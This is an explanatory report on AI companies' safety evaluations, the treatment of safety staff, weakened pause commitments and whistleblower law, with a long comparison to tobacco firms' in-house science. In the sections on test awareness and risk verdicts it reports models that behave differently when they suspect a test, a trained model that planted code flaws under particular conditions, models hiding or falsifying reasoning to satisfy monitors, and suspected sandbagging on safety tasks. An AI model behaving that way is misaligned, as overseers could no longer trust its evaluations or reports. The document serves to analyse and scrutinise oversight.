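The methods differ too much to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. The low figures for simulated coding tasks suggest that models are less suspicious of realistic tests, built from employees' past work, than of invented scenarios about deception.

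How often a model suspects it is being tested matters less than whether the suspicion changes its behaviour, because a test result still holds if the model would have behaved the same way without it. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much such suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction, which leaves readers unsure how far to discount the results.

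Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected Mythos Preview's behaviour. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of test awareness, it became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. OpenAI used a simpler method. It compared Astra with Sol only on coding tasks in which neither model had written that it might be in a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

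Both results are somewhat reassuring, but neither rules out the problem. Anthropic admits in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it has no direct evidence that its method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests. OpenAI's comparison misses any suspicions Astra did not write down, and Astra was better than earlier models at doing difficult work without written reasoning.

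#### How much evidence testers lose

How much a model's ability to recognise tests matters depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 2% of situations of a certain kind. If it never suspects a test, 200 tests have a 98% chance of catching the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises 43% of the tests at random and behaves well in those, the other 114 still have a 90% chance, and testers could make up the difference by running more. But if it recognises every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, and behaves well in those, no number of tests will catch the misbehaviour.

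Models may be most likely to suspect a test when the test matters most. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with a lot of freedom. A review could therefore produce many trustworthy results about ordinary conduct but few about the situations that would worry a board of directors.

Test awareness can also make a review worse than no review. In the earlier example, a firm whose models have a 15% chance of a serious flaw releases one only after a clean result from a review that catches 80% of flaws. If test awareness cut the 80% to 40%, a clean result would leave a 10.5% chance of a flaw, just above the firm's 10% threshold. Executives who knew this would not release the model. Executives who thought the review still caught 80% of flaws would put the chance at 4% and release it. Safety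 staff therefore have to tell executives both whether their tests found a flaw and how likely the tests were to catch one.

### Whether the tests support a verdict of low risk

Anthropic uses its findings to rate a model's overall misalignment risk. The rating depends on how likely the model is to try something harmful and how likely it is to succeed despite monitoring and security. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for its previous models.

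To deal with test awareness, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence from employees' use of the model, since real work is not a test. This makes sense for ordinary work, but employees rarely put a model in extreme or hostile situations. Anthropic also argued that earlier models had shown no sign of hidden dangerous goals, so a model made in a similar way probably had none. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic gave it less weight because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessor.

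Anthropic has also tested its auditors by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the auditors notice. They caught the models in earlier exercises but missed the latest one, which put flaws into code only under particular conditions. Anthropic's monitoring caught it. The company says the result fits its view that audits can miss rare behaviour, and that this model would have done no harm given how employees currently use its models. That may be true, but employees' tools change, and a new one could trigger the behaviour.

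#### METR's partial agreement

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

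METR also wrote that it was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant to keeping the model on the market, but nobody has it before a release. Executives deciding whether to launch the model would have had to rely more on the tests that METR doubted. A verdict can therefore turn out to be right even if the evidence at the time did not fully justify it.

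Reviewers reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's pilot report in 2025. Anthropic says that METR and an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's alignment work both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument. METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on the risks of automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR was objecting to the reasoning rather than saying that the risk was high.

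#### What a worse verdict changed

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but raised it because it was less certain. It also had a copy of Mythos 5 check the draft report against internal documents and messages, which took 24 minutes. Such a check may catch omissions quickly, but people who doubt that the company can trust its models have little reason to trust the check.

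Axios reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing development despite the higher estimate. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, still rating the risk as low, and gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the November rating, but argued that Anthropic's judgements about risk categories come down to "vibes", even if they usually lead to good decisions. If reviewers can't say in advance what evidence would make the risk too high, a worse finding may change how they describe the risk without affecting whether the model is released.

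OpenAI's claims about Astra led to a similar disagreement. The company called Astra its most aligned model, but Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model deliberately and covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was underperforming in this way on safety-related tasks it disliked. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

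## What happens to staff who object and to the rules they wrote

Four weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had publicly criticised the model's falling monitorability. Two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs the same day. A company may listen to its safety staff until their advice threatens a launch, a secret or a lead over competitors. It can then dismiss them, or keep them and rewrite the rules they rely on.

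### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper urging AI companies to preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. By August 2026, Balesni and several colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would remove that ability. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in Hindustan Times). He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

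Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

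On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

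OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI's research leaders denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

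All three dismissed researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

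Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages are poor evidence of a leak, because security-minded people use them routinely, but they also erased a record that might have cleared the researchers. Marcus Williams, who had voiced similar worries about Astra in public, was not among the three, which counts a little against the idea that OpenAI was punishing criticism. The facts fit a company that tolerates public complaint but is strict about contact with outsiders. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported earlier dismissals over alleged leaks, in 2024. One of the two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

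Whatever the motive, the dismissals may make it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's work. An evaluator with three weeks and a few terabytes of logs depends on employees to say where to look. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but fear would be reasonable when nobody knows which conversation led to the three dismissals.

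In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked for clearer rules and urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its models' monitorability, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggests that clear rules on outside contact would be an early test. Anthropic had just announced such a rule, which gave METR staff "employee-like access." It told Anthropic employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architecture, so researchers there can at least tell which conversations are safe.

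### Departures among OpenAI's safety leaders

OpenAI had already reorganised its safety staff that summer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues in July that he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). OpenAI put the safety teams under Glaese, who already led alignment, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. It also means they report to an executive responsible for both research and safety.

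The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which describe much the same arrangement. Separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. If the Financial Times is right, no single team below Jain now sees all the risks together.

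This was at least the third upheaval in the team's short history. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to work on healthcare the following spring. Even then, a spokesperson said that several teams were sharing the preparedness work. Safety staff who need years to build trust with product managers would find these changes disruptive, even if each had a sensible reason.

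In the best-known case, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Altman and Brockman replied that it was fine if safety pushed back release dates, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The company said other teams would take over the work.

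The 2026 reorganisation has so far gone better than we would expect from this history. In September, under Jain, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment faults. That decision would be hard to explain if merging safety with research had left the safety staff powerless, though political pressure that month may have helped them.

Not every safety leader left in protest. Joshua Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years and had run teams working on safety and the company's mission, announced in July that he was leaving. He said he had been considering it for some time and thought he could pursue AI safety from outside a leading developer. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists him alongside the heads of product, revenue and the video generator Sora, among others. OpenAI was losing senior people outside safety too, at least two of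 them because of illness, so some of the safety departures were probably ordinary turnover.

David Robinson's resignation is stronger evidence of lost influence. Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, so he knew both the rules and how OpenAI applied them. In an essay for The Atlantic that autumn, he wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a different culture, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

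Robinson objected to releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. A framework with thresholds can stop the release of a model known to be too dangerous, but it still allows the company to release other models and learn about lesser dangers from their users.

### Coxon's resignation and the fears of November 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention, worked on pretraining, not safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to an account of his Wall Street Journal interview in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole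 industry slowed down. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon therefore wasn't complaining that executives had ignored his advice. If he is right, a company could follow its safety team's advice on every release and still be reckless, because competition determines how fast it builds the next model.

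Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Axios still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November, so it seems a senior employee there can say such things and keep the job. Anthropic may find this easier to tolerate because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives similar warnings. A better test would be what happens to an employee who publicly opposes a launch that Amodei wants.

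By November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm*. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

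OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned a delay to pretraining, apparently the one Amodei announced six days later. If so, Anthropic had decided on the delay before the article appeared, though the internal debate behind the article may have contributed to that decision.

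The report is good evidence that the worry was widespread, but it doesn't show what share of the staff had it, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. It also recorded a fear about what executives would do while the models were still unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is true, and it counts against the compromise some employees favoured, because a model that deceives its monitors can do damage inside the company, where the law regulates it least.

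Politicians responded quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar saying that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Outsiders would learn much more from public testimony than from anonymous quotations, particularly if staff could name the model, the finding and the executive who received it.

### What became of the promise to pause

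One purpose of a written threshold is to remain in effect after the people who wrote it have left. Anthropic's promise to pause is the most important test of this, because the company was known for that promise.

Under its promise before February 2026, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability in advance and decided which safeguards each one required. Its staff tested new models to see whether they had reached a level. If a model had, Anthropic needed the matching safeguards before it could go ahead. Anthropic also pledged to halt development if it could not control the risk, but The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company has since removed that pledge.

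Version 3 of the policy still has capability thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for a model to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research, but they are now part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own firmest duties are to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and to update the analysis for much more capable models. The company now mainly has to explain itself after a finding that might once have stopped development.

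Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe is serious, since the least careful companies would then set the pace. But any developer can make this argument at any time, because there is always a competitor. It is also strongest when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners and its staff would most need the promise to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped invent rules like Anthropic's, had wanted to drop the unilateral pause since at least July 2025. Anthropic released version 3 on 24 February, the same day it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. That timing looks suspicious, but the model can't have been the original reason for the change. At least one of the people behind such rules agreed with loosening them, although outsiders tend to assume in these cases that executives have overruled the safety staff.

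The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in the July 2026 AI Safety Index that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped such commitments. They called this "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. The seven reviewers included prominent critics of the industry such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They relied on published material, which is a weakness when they judge internal practice but matters less here, because a public promise is easy to compare with the version that replaced it.

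Thresholds did seem to constrain companies in the short run. OpenAI paused some work on Astra within a day of its testers' finding in August. Rewriting its framework that week would have been embarrassing and perhaps illegal under California law. Between models, executives have months to revise a rule and can present the revision as an improvement. Eleven days after the finding, OpenAI promised to revise its framework.

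So a threshold written by staff can restrain executives when a model reaches it unexpectedly, but it protects much less against a danger that executives can see coming. Anthropic can still show restraint without such a promise, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November. But with the promise gone, employees can no longer point to a published sentence and say that the company has to stop.

### Whether Anthropic published its Mythos discussion on time

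Even the duty to publish caused a dispute within weeks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably missed one of the new deadlines and may have missed another. Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview.

The first deadline falls when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic treated the announcement of 7 April as a public deployment of this kind, although only selected organisations received the model. But many of the launch partners, who included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using it for several weeks. If giving the model to a limited group counts as public deployment, it is hard to see why the earlier access didn't count too. Anthropic's policy did not define public deployment,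 and the company could answer that the partners were in a research programme.

Under the second deadline, which covers internal use, Anthropic must publish the discussion within 30 days of determining that a model its staff are using poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published 42 days after opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use. If it made the determination on the first day, the discussion was due around 25 March. If it made the determination after 8 March, or never made it, the discussion was not late. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models, but did not say whether the increase was significant. The post's author was unsure whether Anthropic had missed this deadline. The author also consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed the case for a breach as strong.

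The delay probably did little harm, and the author admits to nitpicking about details that hardly affect the largest risks. The policy's wording matters more, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic "determines" that a model is covered, and the policy set no deadline for deciding. Executives who wanted more time could put off the decision without breaking the rule, and a tester who thought the model was covered could not start the 30-day period. The policy would constrain executives more if Anthropic had to decide before internal use began, as the author suggests.

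The dispute also shows that little happens when outsiders suspect a breach. The policy is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines would not necessarily have had legal consequences. Outsiders raised the matter by comparing dates in the company's documents, but they could not learn when, or whether, anyone inside had made the determination.

### What protection an employee has

California's Senate Bill 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

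Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the employee who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter. This could get a warning past a manager who wants to launch, although a quarterly briefing may come too late when a model goes from its first tests to release in six weeks.

The protection does not cover much of what staff did in 2026. The law's list of recipients does not include reporters, the public, or outside researchers such as those at METR and Redwood Research. The law defines catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported that a model often misleads users about its work would have to connect that fault to such an incident or to a breach of the law. Coxon,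 a pretraining researcher, might not have been a protected employee, and a general warning about the race to superintelligence might not have qualified as a specific danger.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang come closer to qualifying for the law's protection, because their jobs concerned safety and they say they raised the loss of monitorability with people in authority. They would probably still have to show that they had described a sufficiently specific danger and that doing so contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would answer that it would have dismissed anyone who handled information as they did. The published accounts describe a letter, interviews and posts on X, but no lawsuit or complaint to the Attorney General.

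Staff may still be using the official channels. Reports to the Attorney General can stay confidential, and companies don't publish how many internal reports they receive or what they do about them. A channel that works perfectly might therefore leave no public trace, but so might one that nobody trusts. An annual count of reports, and of decisions that changed because of them, would help to distinguish the two.

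Private agreements also affect what people can say. In 2024, OpenAI dropped its clause against criticising the company and released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had made the same promise to them, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). Those exceptions may have covered some of the most senior leavers, who are the most likely to have negotiated their own terms.

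Many employees stay quiet for reasons the law can't address. In 2024, staff at leading AI companies privately shared their worries for a report commissioned by the US State Department. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, many of them expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Whistleblower protection might save their salaries, but it can't make executives consult them about the next launch.

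### Lost influence or a threat that works

Some people who resigned may have given up on influencing the company, which fits Robinson's departure and probably Leike's. Others may have found a more effective way to influence it, and Coxon's departure is the best example of this.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon resigned, and that the chief executives of leading developers called for a slowdown. Three days after the resignation, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Wiblin thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the little effort people have put into it, and attributes this to companies' fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys.

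Coxon's resignation was only one cause of the executives' calls for a slowdown, which also followed months of work by people who still had their jobs. Korbak had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on it had shocked him. Wang had promoted the idea of "pacing" AI development, which more than a thousand employees of AI companies endorsed in a letter that July. Coxon's resignation made this work famous, but might have achieved little without it.

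Coxon's influence also seems to have come more from the public than from his value as an employee. Anthropic could replace one pretraining researcher, but ignoring lawmakers and tens of millions of readers would have been difficult, especially while it was preparing to sell shares. Others may find the effect hard to repeat. An Anthropic safety researcher who left earlier in 2026 to write poetry, warning that the world was in peril, did not set off anything comparable. Coxon had the advantage of resigning days after METR's report and the launch of Astra.

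OpenAI's behaviour in October suggests that it did not strongly fear losing safety staff. It dismissed three prominent researchers at once, a few weeks after Coxon's departure had attracted so much attention. Either it considered their conduct serious enough to accept the damage, or it did not expect much damage. If it had feared an exodus, it would at least have had reason to give the remaining staff a fuller explanation.

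The changes that followed Coxon's resignation concerned the industry's pace and outsiders' access, but none of the companies is known to have altered a particular release because someone quit. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within two weeks of his resignation. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after he resigned, when public alarm was still high, but it said this was because the model had failed to meet the standard set by people who still worked there.

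## Tobacco companies' in-house science

People who doubt that AI developers will listen to their safety staff often point to the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers also employed scientists to study the dangers of their product, and lawsuits later made millions of pages of the companies' internal records public. Outsiders can now compare those scientists' findings with the products the companies sold, which they can't yet do for AI companies.

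Much of the evidence comes from a fraud case that the US government brought in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the main cigarette makers had deceived the public in most of the ways the government alleged. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the companies' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

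### The research committee of 1954

The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, filed in 2007 during the appeal, follows Kessler's findings on how the tobacco companies responded to studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Several such studies had appeared by 1953. In December of that year, the presidents of five companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954, the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

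John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, had persuaded the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the plan was to fund research that would amplify doubts about the link between smoking and disease.

A board of outside scientists assessed applications for the committee's ordinary grants. The committee's first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought heredity might explain much of lung cancer. Many of the grants paid for respectable work on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease, but that work seldom tested whether cigarettes caused either disease. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who has testified against the companies, regards much of this research as a distraction. Allan Brandt, a Harvard historian who testified for the government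 in Kessler's court, has argued that the companies paid for science largely to keep a controversy going.

Lawyers controlled separate funding through "special projects" and several special accounts, some of which paid for research that might produce helpful witnesses. The Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended which projects to fund and that each company then approved them. Kessler agreed that executives and lawyers had directed joint research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she wrote that the industry's lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the fraud.

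The committee was poorly placed to change cigarettes, because it mostly funded research on disease and had no say over what the companies made. Hill & Knowlton also sought an understanding that no company would advertise its cigarettes as less likely to cause what it called "you-know-what". This would have given companies less reason to look for a less dangerous cigarette, because they would have had trouble telling customers about it. The understanding did not hold completely, since companies soon advertised filters in ways that implied filtered cigarettes were safer.

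### What the companies' own scientists reported

In private, the companies' scientists gave much clearer advice. In 1956, researchers at R.J. Reynolds reported that cigarette smoke contained highly carcinogenic compounds and recommended removing them almost completely. In 1962, another internal Reynolds report called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming". The research director at Philip Morris acknowledged in 1958 that there was growing evidence that heavy smoking contributed to lung cancer. William Farone, who directed applied research there from 1977 to 1984, testified that he never talked with a scientist at the company who said smoking doesn't cause disease.

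The companies continued to tell the public that it was an open question whether smoking harmed health. Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a document from the late 1960s: "Doubt is our product." In 1970, the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying group, published an advertisement claiming that the question about smoking and health was "still a question" after more than 20 years of research.

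Some of the research was a sincere attempt to make smoking less dangerous. In 1962, scientists from Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, met in Southampton and agreed on a secret programme. According to PBS, they wanted either to disprove that smoking caused lung cancer or to find and remove the harmful parts of smoke. They built a laboratory at Harrogate and planned to use 6,000 mice.

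These scientists had done what, under the standard view, safety staff should do. The executives understood the findings well enough to see how much they could hurt the companies in court, so lawyers took an interest in what the scientists studied and wrote down. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* describes an internal memo about Reynolds. After the company's scientist Claude Teague reviewed the evidence against cigarettes in 1953, lawyers said his report should not circulate. One leading lawyer told scientists to put "alleged" before every mention of carcinogens.

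### Research the companies stopped

Reynolds had its own biological laboratory in Winston-Salem, where researchers exposed mice, rats and rabbits to cigarette smoke. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a December 1969 memo by someone who had met a Reynolds scientist at an industry meeting. The scientist had mentioned that rats exposed to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes developed emphysema.

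Three months later, Reynolds closed the project. Joseph Bumgarner, one of its scientists, later testified that the company ordered him and 25 colleagues to hand their notebooks to the legal department and then fired them. He said lawyers and executives feared that people suing the industry would use the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996). He was recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and a dismissed employee may have a grievance, but his account fits the memo about Reynolds's lawyers. The closure had no known effect on the company's cigarettes at the time, but Reynolds lost a way to find out whether a redesigned cigarette would do less damage to the lungs.

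#### Nicotine at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble, who later gave written testimony for the Department of Justice, spent four years at Philip Morris studying how nicotine affects behaviour. His job included looking for a nicotine substitute that would satisfy smokers and be easier on the heart. In a 1983 study, he gave rats intravenous nicotine in doses similar to what a smoker gets from a cigarette. The rats learned to press a lever for more, which is a standard sign that a drug may be addictive.

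Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw his paper on the study before it appeared in a journal. In April 1984, while smokers' families were filing a wave of lawsuits, the company shut the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that managers congratulated him on his work and told him to hand in his badge. When he and his colleague Paul Mele talked about their research after leaving, company lawyers wrote to warn them that they had broken their confidentiality agreements.

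The public learned of the withdrawn paper ten years later, when Representative Henry Waxman released it at a hearing. Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results, according to the Los Angeles Times that April. The company pointed out in Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* that it had let DeNoble publish some of his other nicotine studies. Many companies that control research can likewise allow harmless papers and still block one that would hurt them.

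Philip Morris never sold a cigarette with the kind of nicotine substitute DeNoble was looking for. His group might not have found a good one even if the laboratory had stayed open, so closing it may have had little effect on the company's products. The closure had a larger effect on what smokers and regulators knew, since Philip Morris and its competitors went on denying that nicotine was addictive.

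#### Liggett's safer cigarette

Company scientists came closest to changing a product at Liggett. In the 1970s, a team that included the chemist James Mold added palladium and magnesium nitrate to tobacco. Condensed smoke from the new cigarettes produced far fewer tumours than ordinary smoke when painted on the skin of mice, but Liggett never sold the cigarettes.

Mold testified in a 1988 lawsuit that company lawyers had taken control of the project and attended its meetings. He believed Liggett dropped it because selling a safer cigarette would have implied that its other cigarettes were dangerous. That is a plausible reason for a company facing lawsuits. But executives could also reasonably have doubted that smokers would buy the cigarette, or that it was safer for people, since tests on mouse skin are a poor guide to effects on human lungs.

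Liggett broke with its competitors in 1997 by admitting that smoking causes disease. Kessler thought the company unlikely to commit further fraud and left it out of her final orders.

#### Jeffrey Wigand at Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, who became head of research at Brown & Williamson in 1989, said he had hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette. He testified in 1995 that the company had abandoned that work, and that a lawyer had removed damaging material from the minutes of a scientific meeting. He also said he had objected to coumarin, a flavouring that caused tumours in laboratory animals, but that the company kept it in pipe tobacco because removing it would hurt sales.

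Brown & Williamson dismissed Wigand in 1993. It denied his accusations and sued him for revealing confidential information. By his account, he had proposed removing the ingredient coumarin, and executives had weighed that against revenue. If he is right, the dispute is the clearest example among these cases of an adviser losing an argument about a product already on sale.

| Company | What the scientists found or made | How the work ended | Effect on products |
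|---|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | Smoke gave rats emphysema | Closed in 1970, for fear of lawsuits according to a former scientist | None known |
| Liggett | Additives reduced tumours on mouse skin | Dropped around 1980, under lawyers' control according to Mold | Liggett never sold the new cigarette |
| Philip Morris | Rats worked to get nicotine | Laboratory shut in 1984 during a wave of lawsuits | None known |
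| Brown & Williamson | Wigand objected to coumarin and wanted a safer cigarette | Company dismissed him in 1993 | By his account, coumarin stayed in pipe tobacco |

### What reached smokers

Kessler found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents, but that the government had not proved they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. The evidence that companies hid what their scientists knew is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they kept a safer product off the market.

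Tobacco companies sold some products that their scientists had designed to be less harmful. In 1988, Reynolds introduced Premier, which heated a pellet instead of burning tobacco. According to *Lung Deposition Analyses of Inhaled Toxic Aerosols*, Premier greatly reduced the cancer-causing compounds that smokers inhaled. Smokers disliked the taste and smell, and Reynolds withdrew it the following year. In 1994, the company began testing a successor, Eclipse, which was more like an ordinary cigarette. Scientists still found strong carcinogens in the smoke from such products, though usually in smaller amounts than in smoke from burning tobacco.

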